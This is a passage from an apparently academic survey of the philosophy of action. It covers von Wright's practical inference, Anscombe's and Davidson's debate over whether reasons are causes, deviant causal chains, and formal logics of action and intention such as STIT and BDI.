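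By then he had abandoned the stronger claim. Manninen and Tuomela's *Essays on explanation and understanding* (1976) contains his replies to critics and a new essay, "Determinism and the Study of Man". In the essay, he writes that it is "a mistake – of which I myself and others have been guilty" to think that intentionalists are committed to an entailment between the premises of a practical argument and its conclusion. He also now bases the contrast with natural science on social rules and institutions, which he thinks play the part in the study of human beings that laws play in the study of nature.

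Malcolm thought that a weaker bond remains, which he called semi-entailment. We can imagine one assassin who inexplicably does nothing. But if someone kept declaring intentions, making preparations and then doing nothing, for no discoverable reason, we would stop ascribing intentions to them. Von Wright agreed, and described the bond as partly a condition for finding actions intelligible and partly a condition for applying the concept of intention at all. The bond also affects what it means to predict an action. If we know what the traveller intends and thinks necessary, von Wright says, our prediction that he will reserve a seat is a prediction that he won't change his mind.

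Semi-entailment is a plausible account of the concept of intention, but it does little to rule out a causal link between intention and action. We wouldn't call a substance a poison if it never harmed anybody, but poisons still cause deaths.

### Descriptions and events

The case of poison is an instance of Davidson's general reply, given in 1963, to logical connection arguments. Logical relations hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between the events described. Raatikainen gives the example of radiation sickness, which is by definition an illness that radiation causes. "Radiation sickness" and "exposure to radiation" are therefore conceptually linked, but the exposure still makes people ill. In the same way, "his intention to shoot the tyrant" and "his shooting the tyrant" might be logically related descriptions of a cause and its effect.

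W. D. Gean went further. As Hatziioannou explains, he argued that even a strict entailment wouldn't have helped von Wright. If "A occurs" entailed "B occurs", the entailment would hold between two statements, and event A could still have caused event B. An intentionalist would have to show that the events themselves are necessarily connected, however we describe them, and nobody has shown this.

Von Wright can answer that an intention isn't an event, so the causalist has nothing to redescribe. The traveller's intention to go to Copenhagen doesn't happen at any particular moment in the week, and he doesn't have to keep thinking about it. Hatziioannou finds that each side assumes what the other denies, and concludes that von Wright hasn't shown that reasons can't be causes. That seems right, and it is also doubtful that causes have to be events. The thinness of the ice can cause a skater to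 fall through, although the ice is thin all day.

Rex Martin went further and argued that von Wright's schema is itself causal. According to Martin (1990), in *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding*, the schema is a causal principle and is lawlike, even though it isn't a general law. He sets out the causal part of the case more fully in an essay in Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997). On the analysis he uses there, something is a contributory cause of an event if it meets two conditions:

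- It appears among the premises of a sound argument that explains the event.
- Without it, the other premises would not be enough to account for the event.

Martin's example is Caesar's invasion of Britain. British tribes were raiding and unsettling Gaul, Caesar wanted to stop them, and he saw an invasion as the way to do it. Without his desire to stop them, the other facts no longer explain why he invaded, so the desire was a contributory cause. Martin adds that premises which entailed the invasion couldn't explain it, because they would already contain it. When von Wright gave up the entailment, he removed the main obstacle to treating his schema as causal.

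Martin agrees with von Wright that no experience could refute the schema, so he denies that it is a general law. He calls it lawlike because we apply it together with a further test of whether the agent's situation, aim and action make sense together. He imagines a peasant who has cut his leg with a knife and carefully cleans the knife but leaves the wound alone. We can fit this into the schema by supposing that he wants the wound to heal and thinks cleaning the knife will heal it, but the connection still makes no sense to us. Martin argues that the schema, used with this test, is open to revision when people's behaviour doesn't match what we expect.

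Martin's argument works only with a fairly weak notion of cause. The premises must be sufficient for the action, even though they don't entail it and no general law connects the two. Martin answers that the schema itself supplies the connection, but this is hard to distinguish from saying that the premises explain the action. Von Wright could accept most of this argument, since he was willing to call the Sarajevo shots a cause. He would still deny that Caesar's wish produced the invasion in the way a flame produces boiling.

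### Which reason did he act on?

Von Wright also later came to think that he had exaggerated how many explanations fit the schema. In a 1984 essay, published in English in Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's collection, he distinguishes internal reasons, which combine a want with a belief about means, from external reasons. A red light is an external reason to brake, and a question is an external reason to answer. A driver who understands traffic lights can brake because the light is red, and we can explain this without mentioning any end the driver hoped to achieve by braking.

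The essay is mainly about people who have several reasons at once. A man has promised to do something shady and expects a reward for doing it. He does it and says he did it only because he had promised. An acquaintance who has known him for years thinks he did it for the money. He had both reasons, and the dispute is about which of them was effective.

Von Wright answers that the effective reasons are the ones in light of which we understand the action. He holds that no further fact, in the man's mind or his brain, makes one of them the real reason. The acquaintance may persuade the man by reminding him of how he has behaved in the past. Von Wright describes this as putting existing facts into a new picture, and denies that the man has discovered a connection that was already there. Usually the agent's own account settles the matter, but neither he nor the acquaintance has the final authority.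 The test of truth is whether they come to agree, though sometimes they never do.

This is hard to believe, though it is consistent with his view that intentionality isn't something behind behaviour. If the man acted for the money, he surely did so on the day, before anyone discussed it. Von Wright also allows the acquaintance to support his explanation with a prediction, for example that the man won't keep his next promise unless it pays. If the prediction comes true, the obvious explanation is that the prospect of money moves this man and the thought of his promise doesn't. This would be a fact about him that doesn't depend on how anybody understands his action, and causalists think they can say what kind of fact it is.

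### Anscombe against the schema

Anscombe also rejected the causal account of intention, but she didn't accept von Wright's schema as an alternative. She criticised it in "Von Wright on Practical Inference", in the Library of Living Philosophers volume *Georg Henrik Von Wright* (1989), which also contains his reply to Malcolm.

Anscombe also objects that the agent's wanting or intending isn't a premise. In *Intention* she had already left "I want to feed the guests" out of the cook's reasoning, and von Wright puts it back as his first premise. A comparison with belief helps explain her objection. Someone who sees that the river has frozen may infer that the ferry won't run. The premise is that the river has frozen, not "I believe that the river has frozen", which would be a fact about the person and no reason to think the ferry won't run. The person has to believe the premise to reason from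 it, but the belief isn't an additional premise. Similarly, the cook has to want supper to reason towards making it, but the reasoning is about noodles, water and stoves.

Anscombe also denies that practical reasoning needs its own kind of validity, or a special logic to guarantee the final step to action. For example, if the stove is on, the water will boil, and if the water boils, the noodles will cook. A guest who notices that the stove is on can infer that the noodles will cook. A cook who wants the noodles to cook can turn on the stove. They use the same facts, with the same logical relations between them, for different purposes. The guest reasons from the stove to the noodles and arrives at a belief, while the cook reasons from the noodles to the stove and arrives at an action.

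This explains why the two philosophers disagree about means. Von Wright's second premise is that the agent thinks a certain means is necessary, because otherwise the conclusion wouldn't follow. Anscombe and other critics objected that people very often use means they think are sufficient but not necessary. The cook could have used the other ring, or a kettle. Von Wright considers an explanation incomplete if it leaves this choice open, but Anscombe does not, because the cook's reasoning was never meant to prove that she had to use this ring.

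The silent assassin is also less of a problem for her. His failure to act is just as baffling on her account, but it isn't a counterexample, because she never claimed that reasons guarantee action. Von Wright needed such a guarantee, or something close to it, because he wanted his schema to explain history as Hempel's laws were supposed to explain physics.

In his reply, von Wright conceded that "practical inference" was a misleading name. He wanted to show how the concepts of intention, belief and action fit together and to give a standard for explaining what people do, not to describe how they deliberate. Hatziioannou concludes that criticisms of the schema as an account of deliberation therefore do not count against it. This is fair, but the concession also shows that explaining an action and deliberating about it are very different projects. A historian who knows what Caesar wanted and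 what he thought necessary can use the schema to explain the invasion of Britain. If Caesar had applied it to himself, he would have predicted that he would invade, but he would still have had to decide whether to do it.

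## Are reasons causes after all?

Von Wright denied that, in the case of the shady promise, any further fact made either the promise or the reward the man's real reason. Davidson had argued twenty years earlier, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), that there must be such a fact and that it is causal.

In 1963, many philosophers would have denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, the source of this example, Davidson did more than anyone to end that consensus, and many philosophers now think causalism is obviously true.

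### The missing "because"

Davidson calls the reason for which someone acts a primary reason. It consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include moral principles, lasting tastes and sudden whims, and they needn't involve thinking the action is worthwhile. Davidson says a man might long all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally drink it, without ever believing it was worth doing.

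Like Anscombe, Davidson thinks a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. If I flip a switch and unknowingly warn a prowler that I am at home, my wanting the light on explains why I flipped the switch, but not why I warned the prowler.

Anscombe could accept most of this. The disagreement begins with Davidson's example of a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. All of this could be true even if he goes to the gym only to see his friends. He would then have a reason to exercise, but he wouldn't be exercising for that reason. So we need to know what "He exercised because he wanted to lose weight" adds to "He exercised and he wanted to lose weight". Davidson's answer is that the man's desire and belief caused him to exercise.

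A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, thought that we explain an action by putting it in its context. For example, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it. We understand what he did once we see it as signalling. Davidson replies that the context shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. He might have raised it to wave to a friend. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action, but points out that we often redescribe things by mentioning their causes, as when we call an injury a burn.

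Davidson argues that reasons are causes by appealing to the lack of an alternative. He thinks only a causal account promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions, so a good non-causal explanation of the "because" that links them would defeat his argument.

He also answers several objections to treating reasons as causes:

- Wants and beliefs are states, and some philosophers thought that only events could be causes. But a bridge can collapse because of a structural defect, and there is usually a suitable event as well. The driver, for instance, notices that his turn is coming up.
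- The logical connection argument fails, in his view, because it concerns descriptions and not the events described.
- People usually know their reasons without evidence, which isn't how they learn about most causes. But they can be wrong. Someone who poisons Charles may think he is doing it to spare Charles pain, when he really wants him out of the way.

The last reply also bears on Anscombe's argument that if intentions were causes, people would often be ignorant of their intentions. Davidson can agree that such ignorance is unusual, because he denies that induction is the only way to know about causes.

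### Causes without known laws

Von Wright assumed that if intentions caused actions, there would have to be a general law connecting them. Davidson agrees that we have no such law, and doesn't think we could get one by refining our rough generalisations about what people do. After someone has acted, we pick out one consideration as the reason, but beforehand it was one among many, and we couldn't have worked out from our generalisations how much weight the agent would give it.

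But people often know causes without knowing laws. If I see a rock hit a window and the window break, I know that the rock broke it, although I can't state a law that predicts which blows will break which windows.

Davidson still thinks, like Hume, that every causal relation falls under a law. But he takes "A caused B" to imply only that some law covers the two events under some description, not that a law uses the terms in which we have described A and B. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. Similarly, a reason can cause an action without there being a law about reasons, since the law that covers a want and an action might be neurological or physical and needn't mention wanting.

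If Davidson is right, von Wright can't use the lack of a law connecting intentions and actions to show that intentions don't cause actions. In *Making Something Happen*, Keil (2007) argues that "reasons versus causes" was a misleading name for the earlier debate. Its participants mainly disagreed about whether explanations of action needed laws, and left the nature of causation obscure.

But Davidson's solution creates a new difficulty. The page on which the hurricane was reported is irrelevant to the damage it caused, and if the relevant law covers only nerve cells, what the man at the gym wanted may be just as irrelevant to his exercising. Hatziioannou argues that Davidson can't justify the claim that reasons are causally relevant, and concludes that Davidson's causal condition adds nothing to the explanation that the reasons already give. The objection is serious because Davidson introduced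 causation to explain how an action depends on what the agent wanted, so it isn't enough that an event which happens to be a want sets the man's legs in motion.

### The climber

In a footnote to the 1963 essay, Davidson hoped that sufficient conditions for intentional action could be stated. Ten years later, in *Freedom to Act*, he gave up this hope because of the following case. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He has a reason to let go, and it causes him to let go, but he doesn't do so intentionally.

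It doesn't help to add that the want and the belief must first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold, since this further want could unnerve him too. Davidson concludes that reasons have to cause an action in the right way, but he "despair[s] of spelling out" what that way is.

In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, and the causal chain went astray only afterwards. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, calls this non-basic deviance. In basic deviance, as with the climber, the chain goes astray before the agent has done anything intentionally.

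David Armstrong's solution to cases like the gunman's was to require that events roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman's case fails this requirement because his reasoning included a bullet but no pigs. Keil objects to such proposals because events always depart slightly from our plans, and plans leave out most of the details. We therefore need to know how large a departure matters. Armstrong's proposal is still plausible for the gunman's case, but it doesn't explain how the climber's reasoning would have to lead to the movement of his hands for that movement to be intentional.

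Some philosophers have suggested that the intention or want must cause the movement directly, without anything like nervousness in between. Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* takes up the related idea that intentional behaviour needs the right kind of immediate cause, and traces the climber's slip to his awareness of what he has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary actions also have intermediate causes, including events in the nervous system and sometimes further intentions. So a causalist has to say which intermediate causes are acceptable, which is very close to the original problem.

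Another suggestion is that the movement must be sensitive to what the agent intends. If a climber intends to let the rope out slowly, his fingers open slowly, and if he changes his mind, they close again. Fingers loosened by nervousness don't follow his intentions in this way. But suppose a neurologist reads the climber's intentions from a scanner and uses electrodes to move his fingers accordingly. His fingers are now as sensitive to his intentions as the suggestion requires, yet it is doubtful that he is the one letting go. The causalist can add a condition that excludes the neurologist, but then sensitivity isn't what makes an action intentional.

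Other causalists require the intention to guide the movement as it unfolds and correct it when it goes wrong. Alfred Mele describes agents whose motor systems shut down whenever something interferes with normal guidance. Even when unnerved, such a climber would never drop his companion by accident. According to Keil, Mele admits that he is stipulating what these agents are like and leaves open whether human beings work the same way.

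Guidance seems the best of the three suggestions, and it fits the shopper who puts back the margarine. But the body also guides movements that people don't make intentionally, such as the small adjustments that keep them upright. If guidance means only that something in the body corrects the movement, it can't distinguish intentional actions from these adjustments. If it means that the agent guides the movement, the explanation already uses the idea of an agent doing something.

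Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave the details to neurophysiologists. Keil doubts this, because no law of nature distinguishes deviant chains from normal ones. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. A physiologist can describe what happens in the climber's nerves, but someone must first say which cases are intentional.

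Davidson didn't think that any of this refuted causalism. He argued that we can know that reasons cause actions without being able to define intentional action in causal terms, just as we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing the relevant law. This is a fair reply, but it weakens his 1963 argument, in which causation was supposed to explain what it is to act for a reason. If we can identify the right kind of causation only as the kind involved in acting for a reason, he has given at most part of that explanation. In her 1989 essay on von Wright, Anscombe went further and claimed that any causal connection we could recognise would be the wrong one.

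### Anscombe's view of causes

In *Causality and Determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Anscombe attacked the assumption that causes need laws. She did not conclude that actions have no causes, or that they would lack causes if no laws governed them. She argued that an effect comes from its cause, as a child comes from its parents. Whether the cause made the effect necessary, and whether similar causes always have similar effects, are further questions.

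One of Anscombe's examples is a contagious disease. If I catch it after contact with only one person who has it, we suppose that I caught it from that person. But if I had asked a doctor after the contact whether I would fall ill, the doctor could probably only have said "maybe". Anscombe says we can understand the claim that the contact caused my illness without first settling whether there is a full set of conditions, unknown to doctors, under which people always catch the disease.

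Hume argued that we never observe one thing causing another, only one thing regularly following another. Anscombe answered that children learn to report causation when they learn verbs such as "push", "cut" and "knock over", and can learn the general word "cause" later. Someone who sees a dog knock over a vase has seen the dog cause something.

Von Wright and Davidson both thought that causes require laws, although they drew opposite conclusions about intentions. Anscombe rejects this assumption, so she can't object to causalism on the ground that no law connects reasons with actions. She objects instead to what causalists treat as the cause.

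In "The Causation of Action" (1983), Anscombe accepts that a physiologist can trace the movement of an arm back through the muscles and nerves. But she thinks it is a mistake to suppose that "carrying out" an intention refers to a causal relation between the intention and the act. In her view, an intention needn't be a separate psychological state that exists before the action or alongside it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, one way to put this is that intending is a process, like acting, and that someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it.

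This suggests a different account of "because". The cook fills a pan because she is making noodles. Her filling the pan is explained by the larger action it is part of, rather than by something that came before it in her mind. Similarly, the man at the gym may be in the middle of losing weight or of an evening with his friends, and his exercising may be part of only one of these.

But people can intend things that they are not in the process of doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. It is hard to say that he is walking home by the shortest route, but he is still trying to. If he is not doing so, a causalist will say that only a state of intending can connect his steps with that end. Anscombe could answer that people can be doing something even when they are doing it badly, as a man can be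 baking a cake that is bound to collapse. The walker is a harder case, because he can no longer do what he intends, however well he walks from now on.

It is also unclear which kinds of causation Anscombe's account of intentional action excludes. Carr (2022), in *Causality, determination and necessitation in free human action*, notes that the requirement of practical knowledge doesn't by itself settle whether agents cause their actions, and doesn't obviously rule it out. She argues, however, that if we combine *Intention* with the 1971 lecture, we can't characterise free action as something the agent causes. This conclusion concerns only agents as causes, so events in the body, or things other people say, could still be among the causes of what someone does.

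### Purposes without mental causes

George Wilson and Scott Sehon respond more directly to Davidson's challenge. As teleological realists, they hold that it can simply be a fact that someone did one thing in order to achieve another, and that this fact doesn't consist in anything about mental causes.

For Wilson, a man who exercises to lose weight intends the exercising he is doing to make him thinner. Mele objected that someone could have this intention without it influencing what he did, so we must add that it caused the behaviour. The reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that Mele has misunderstood the proposal. Wilson takes the movement's being directed at an end as basic, rather than explaining it by adding a mental state to the movement.

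Wilson's view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why someone who turns left in order to get to Katmandu must want to get there and think that the road on the left will take him there. A causalist can explain this, since on the causal view a want and a belief produce the action. Wilson also has trouble with people who intend to do something later and haven't begun. He has to say that they are already doing something with that intention, even if they are only waiting.

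According to Sehon, we can tell which end someone has by looking for the one that makes the best sense of what he does and of what he would do if things were different. If the man would stop going to the gym once his friends stopped, even though going would still help him lose weight, then he probably goes to see them. Sehon thinks such facts support a claim about the man's purpose, and that we don't need to find a cause behind it. Causalists use the same facts as evidence of what causes him to go.

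In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru defends causalism but thinks that Wilson, Sehon and Carl Ginet have met Davidson's challenge. Capraru therefore offers a new argument for causalism. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence.

A non-causalist could answer by appealing to the connection between reasons and behaviour that Malcolm called semi-entailment. We wouldn't say that creatures had reasons if their behaviour rarely fitted those reasons, so it is no coincidence that creatures with reasons usually act on them. This explains why we don't ascribe reasons to creatures that behave erratically, but not how there come to be creatures that reliably put on a coat when they believe it is cold and want to be warm. Capraru's argument therefore makes it likely that wants and beliefs affect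 behaviour, though it doesn't show that acting for an end consists in their affecting it.

### Changing the king's mind

Raatikainen argues that von Wright's own theory of causation supports causalism. Von Wright defines causes by what we could bring about or prevent, but he also assumes that causes need laws. Raatikainen thinks these fit poorly together, and that von Wright should have kept the definition and dropped the assumption.

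Suppose a king declares war because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that a neighbouring country is planning to invade. If an envoy had persuaded him that it wasn't, he wouldn't have declared war. So we could have prevented the declaration by changing the belief, and by von Wright's definition the belief was a cause of the declaration. The same is true of the king's intentions, and neither causal claim requires a law about kings. Raatikainen had already defended this view in a Finnish essay, *Teon teoria ja historiallinen selittäminen* (2011), with examples from historical research. He has studied the Club War, for example, a peasant uprising of 1596 in what is now Finland. He concludes that understanding people's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, not an alternative to it.

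Raatikainen's approach also helps with the problem of the page number. The hurricane would have done the same damage if the *Times* had moved the story from page 5 to page 6, but the king would have acted differently if he had believed something different about his neighbour. So what he believed made a difference, whatever physical laws apply to his brain. Davidson could have used this point, but, as Keil notes, he never discussed von Wright's theory of causation.

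Von Wright would have accepted that the king wouldn't have declared war without the belief. On his schema, the belief is a premise of the king's practical inference, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow. He could add that the envoy changes the king's mind by giving him reasons, which is unlike heating a kettle. But he defines a cause without specifying how we must produce it. Raatikainen's argument therefore succeeds against von Wright's claim that explaining an action by the agent's beliefs and intentions excludes explaining it causally. Von Wright can still deny that the belief is a Humean cause, as he did with the shots at Sarajevo.

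Raatikainen's argument is less of a problem for Anscombe, because one thing can depend on another without being its effect. If my sister hadn't had a child, I wouldn't be an uncle, but the birth didn't cause a second event in which I became one. Whether Vashti's cracking of the egg is part of making a soufflé or an omelette depends on how she understands it, and this dependence is more like my being an uncle than like the king's going to war. Raatikainen's argument does show that Vashti's beliefs and intentions can affect how her hands move, but Anscombe never claimed that actions have no causes. So the argument refutes the claim that no causal account of action is possible, but not her claim that carrying out an intention isn't the same as being caused to move by it.

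The argument also doesn't solve Davidson's problem about the climber. If somebody had talked him out of wanting to be rid of his companion, he wouldn't have become nervous and his grip wouldn't have loosened. By Raatikainen's test, the want caused his grip to loosen. The test gives the same result for a second climber, who has the same want and calmly lets go. A causal model of either case could correctly include an arrow from the want to the hands, although only the second climber let go in order to be rid of the other man.

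## Which logics of action grew out of von Wright's work?

Action can be formalised in logic as well as in causal models. Von Wright published a logic of action in *Norm and Action* (1963), which, according to the Gifford Archives, contains the first half of the lectures he gave at St Andrews in 1959 and 1960. He wanted to formalise obligation and permission, and thought that this required a logic of action, which required a logic of change. Segerberg, in *Getting Started*, includes him among the five modern authors whose work began the field.

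### Opening a door

Von Wright writes pTq to mean that p holds on one occasion and q on the next. If p means that a certain door is open, and ¬p that it is closed, then between two occasions the door can open (¬pTp), close (pT¬p), stay open (pTp) or stay closed (¬pT¬p). These formulas describe only what happens. Putting a d in front makes them describe acts, so d(¬pTp) means that somebody opens the door, and f(¬pTp) means that somebody forbears to open it.

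The chapter *Act and Ability* gives two conditions for each act. The door must be in the right state to begin with, since nobody can open an open door. And, as in his later theory of causes, the outcome must be one that would not have come about "of itself". If a spring pulls a door open as soon as anyone shuts it, people can close that door or hold it closed, but they can't open it. This gives four acts, each with a matching forbearance:

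| Act | Door at first | Door afterwards | Door without the agent | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing about, d(¬pTp): she opens it | closed | open | closed | f(¬pTp): she leaves it closed |
| Preserving, d(pTp): she holds it open | open | open | closed | f(pTp): she lets it close |
| Destroying, d(pT¬p): she closes it | open | closed | open | f(pT¬p): she leaves it open |
| Suppressing, d(¬pT¬p): she holds it closed | closed | closed | open | f(¬pT¬p): she lets it open |

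Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Von Wright says that each of them killed him, even though he would have died without that person's shot. His reason is that the death would not have happened "of itself", a phrase that covers only natural causes, such as springs and strokes, and not what other agents do. *von Wright's Action Revisited* (Lucas, 2006) returns to this idea of one agent acting against nature and bases two further logics of obligation on it.

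In the next chapter, *The Logic of Action*, von Wright gives rules for calculating with these formulas. No two of the eight acts and forbearances can occur together, so denying one leaves the other seven possible. "She doesn't open the door" may mean that she leaves it closed or that she is holding it open. The eight cover every case only for someone with all four abilities. A child who has learnt to open a window but not to close it can't forbear to close it, because forbearing means not doing something that one can do.

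Forbearing in this sense doesn't require the agent to notice the door. Von Wright lists stronger senses, in which people know that they could act, decide not to, or resist a temptation, but he uses the weakest. He even counts someone who can open the door, but tries and fails, as forbearing to open it. He remarks that the agent's intention helps to determine whether a cooler room is the result of an act or a consequence of it, but he doesn't pursue this. His logic therefore classes the cook's boiling the water and her running up the gas bill as acts of the same type, since in each case she brings about something that would not have happened on its own.

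### A tree of choices

In von Wright's logic, whether the agent acts determines the outcome, so the door will be open if she acts and closed if she doesn't. This is too strong because other agents and chance events also affect what happens, as van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci argue in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022). The logic also doesn't distinguish between different things she might do.

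Logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT logics, replace the single alternative with a tree of possibilities. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the "stit" form in 1988, and Perloff's *Stit and the language of agency* (1991) compared it with earlier proposals, of which von Wright's was only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), in 1969 Brian Chellas gave the first clearly semantic account of action, meaning one that states exactly when sentences about action are true.

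Each point in the tree is a moment, with one past and many possible futures. A complete path through the tree is a history. Agents can't usually pick a single history, but by acting they can rule some out. The model therefore sorts the histories that pass through a moment into groups, one for each choice the agent has. Suppose the door is closed, a draught may or may not blow it open, and she can either push it or stay where she is:

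1. She pushes, and there is no draught. The door opens.
2. She pushes, and there is a draught. The door opens.
3. She stays put, and there is no draught. The door stays closed.
4. She stays put, and there is a draught. The door opens.

She can choose between the pair {1, 2} and the pair {3, 4}, but the draught determines which member of the pair becomes actual. On a given history, an agent sees to it that p if two conditions hold:

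- p is true on every history in the group she has chosen.
- p is false on at least one history that was still possible, so p was not inevitable.

In symbols, for agent i, history h and moment m:

(h, m) ⊨ dstit(i, p) if and only if C(i, h) ⊆ |p| and |p| ≠ H

Here H is the set of all histories through m, C(i, h) is the group that contains h, and |p| is the set of histories in H on which p is true. The d stands for "deliberative". A simpler version, named after Chellas, drops the second condition, so every agent counts as seeing to anything that is inevitable.

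If p means that the door will be open a moment from now, then |p| = {1, 2, 4}. On histories 1 and 2 she sees to it that the door will be open, because {1, 2} lies inside |p| and history 3 lies outside it. On history 4 the door will be open, but she doesn't see to it, because her choice also allows history 3.

On history 2, von Wright would have to say that she didn't open the door, since the draught would have opened it anyway. STIT avoids this because it requires that she had another choice after which the door might have stayed closed, but not that it would have stayed closed. STIT also gives the result von Wright wanted for the two gunmen. Each shot guarantees the death, and the death wasn't inevitable, since both men could have held their fire.

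STIT gives a better account than von Wright's of how agents make a difference, but it doesn't represent why they act. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) notes that the classical theory's notion of ability ignores mental attitudes, including whether an action has a purpose. If the man's pumping guarantees that the cistern fills, that the household drinks poison and that a shadow moves on the rockery, then in STIT he sees to all three. The tree of possible histories is the same whether he pumps to kill the household or to earn his wages.

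### Means that have worked before

STIT logics usually have no names for actions either. A model can show that someone sees to it that a parcel is open, but not whether she used scissors or a knife. The logic that van Berkel and colleagues propose names the action. On their definition, she produces an open parcel by cutting the tape if:

- the parcel is closed now
- it is open at every possible next moment at which she has cut the tape
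- she does in fact cut the tape
- there is some possible next moment at which the parcel is still closed

The last condition replaces von Wright's requirement that the parcel would have stayed closed without her.

Van Berkel and colleagues then define means and ends through the agent's experience and expectations. Cutting the tape is an instrument for opening the parcel, for a particular person at a particular time, if it has worked for her at least once before and she expects it to work now. It is an excellent instrument if it has always worked for her. Instruments that sometimes fail can be ranked by their success ratio, which is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. They add an optional minimum number of trials, because otherwise an action that worked the only time she tried it would rank above one that worked 999 times out of 1,000.

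The condition about expectation fits Anscombe's view that nobody can do P in order that Q while accepting that P won't lead to Q. The condition about experience is less plausible. The man at the pump has presumably never poisoned anyone, and knows about the poison only because somebody told him. By this condition, pumping isn't yet an instrument of poisoning for him. Van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge that people also learn about means from advice and education, but leave this for later work.

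A more serious difficulty is that the logic counts turning on the stove as an excellent instrument for running up a gas bill, because it has always had that result for the cook and she expects the same tonight. If the gas company unexpectedly waived the charge, the logic would count this as a failure, because it defines failure by what the agent expected. It represents a purpose simply as a description of a state of affairs, and nothing in the formulas marks the noodles as her purpose and the bill as a side effect.

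### Goals that persist

Researchers in artificial intelligence came to intention from another direction, because an artificial agent needs rules about which goals to keep pursuing and when to give them up. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, drew on Bratman's view that intentions set people problems to solve, rule out conflicting intentions, and lead people to check whether their efforts are succeeding. They take belief and goal as primitive, meaning that they leave them undefined, and use them to define intention. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

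- she believes that p is false now
- she has the goal that p will be true later
- she won't give up this goal until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be

For Cohen and Levesque, to intend an action is roughly to have the persistent goal of doing it in the belief that one is about to do it, which excludes doing it by accident. They also let a goal depend on a reason, so an agent can drop the goal when the reason no longer applies. Von Wright had required the traveller's intention to last until the deadline for booking his seat, and Cohen and Levesque include this kind of persistence in their definition of intention.

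Persistence also helps distinguish side effects from what an agent intends. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is sure that it will hurt. Every future she has chosen therefore includes pain, so pain is one of her goals in the technical sense. But if she learned about anaesthetics, she would drop this goal at once, without believing that the pain had already happened or never could. The goal isn't persistent, so she doesn't intend the pain. The test is sensible, but the definition applies it only to what actually happens. If the patient never hears of anaesthetics and has the tooth filled, her goal of pain may last as long as her goal of having the filling.

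Cohen and Levesque's theory belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition in artificial intelligence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) credits the main version of BDI to Rao and Georgeff, who treat intention as a primitive alongside belief and desire. In *A logic of intention and attempt*, Lorini and Herzig (2008) put attempts between intentions and actions, which lets them distinguish trying and failing from doing nothing. All these logics describe how a rational agent manages its aims, but the modeller has to specify the aims.

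### Adding intention to STIT

In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) adds knowledge, intention and obligation to a STIT logic. His opening example is a driver who has killed a traffic officer at a school crossing and is on trial for first-degree murder. Following Jan Broersen, he distinguishes causal responsibility (she brought about the death), informational responsibility (she did so knowingly) and motivational responsibility (she did so knowingly and intentionally).

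In this logic, an agent's intentions are sets of possibilities, all of them compatible with what she knows before she chooses. Any two of these sets overlap, which keeps her intentions consistent. She intends that p if p is true throughout at least one of them. Suppose the cook knows that she can't boil the water without adding to the gas bill. Then the bill goes up in every possibility in which the water boils, so if she intends to boil the water, she also intends to add to the bill. The definition therefore can't separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Motivational responsibility also combines agency, knowledge and intention without Davidson's "because", much as "He exercised and he wanted to lose weight" doesn't say that he exercised because he wanted to lose weight.

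*Guises and Perspectives* (2026) suggests connecting agency and intention with the rule that if an agent sees to it that p, then the agent intends that p. This reserves "seeing to it" for intentional action, but it doesn't explain which of the many things the man at the pump guarantees are intentional.

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) work outside STIT, but their argument applies to any logic that represents what someone intends by a set of possibilities. In their example, a monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies, and a citizen knows this. "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go on ceremonies" are then true in exactly the same possibilities, yet she may intend only the first. They say this is because she controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money. Their logic adds the agent's decision problem, which is the question she is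 trying to settle about what to do, and she can intend only what bears on that question.

Of all these logics, this one comes closest to Anscombe's idea that an action is intentional only under some descriptions, because two descriptions can be about different things even if they are always true together. But Khaitovich and Özgün also hold that an agent who controls two outcomes, and knows that the one she intends brings the other with it, should intend both. The man who pumps only for his wages knows that the water is poisoned, and he could spare the household by stopping. If this gives him control over the poisoning, their principle implies that he intends it. They could reply that he doesn't control what the water does, just as the taxpayer doesn't control the monarch. But then a man who pumps in order to poison the household doesn't control the poisoning either, and he certainly intends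 it. The two men control the same things but pump for different ends, so the modeller has to put that difference into their decision problems.

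## Can intention be defined inside a causal model?

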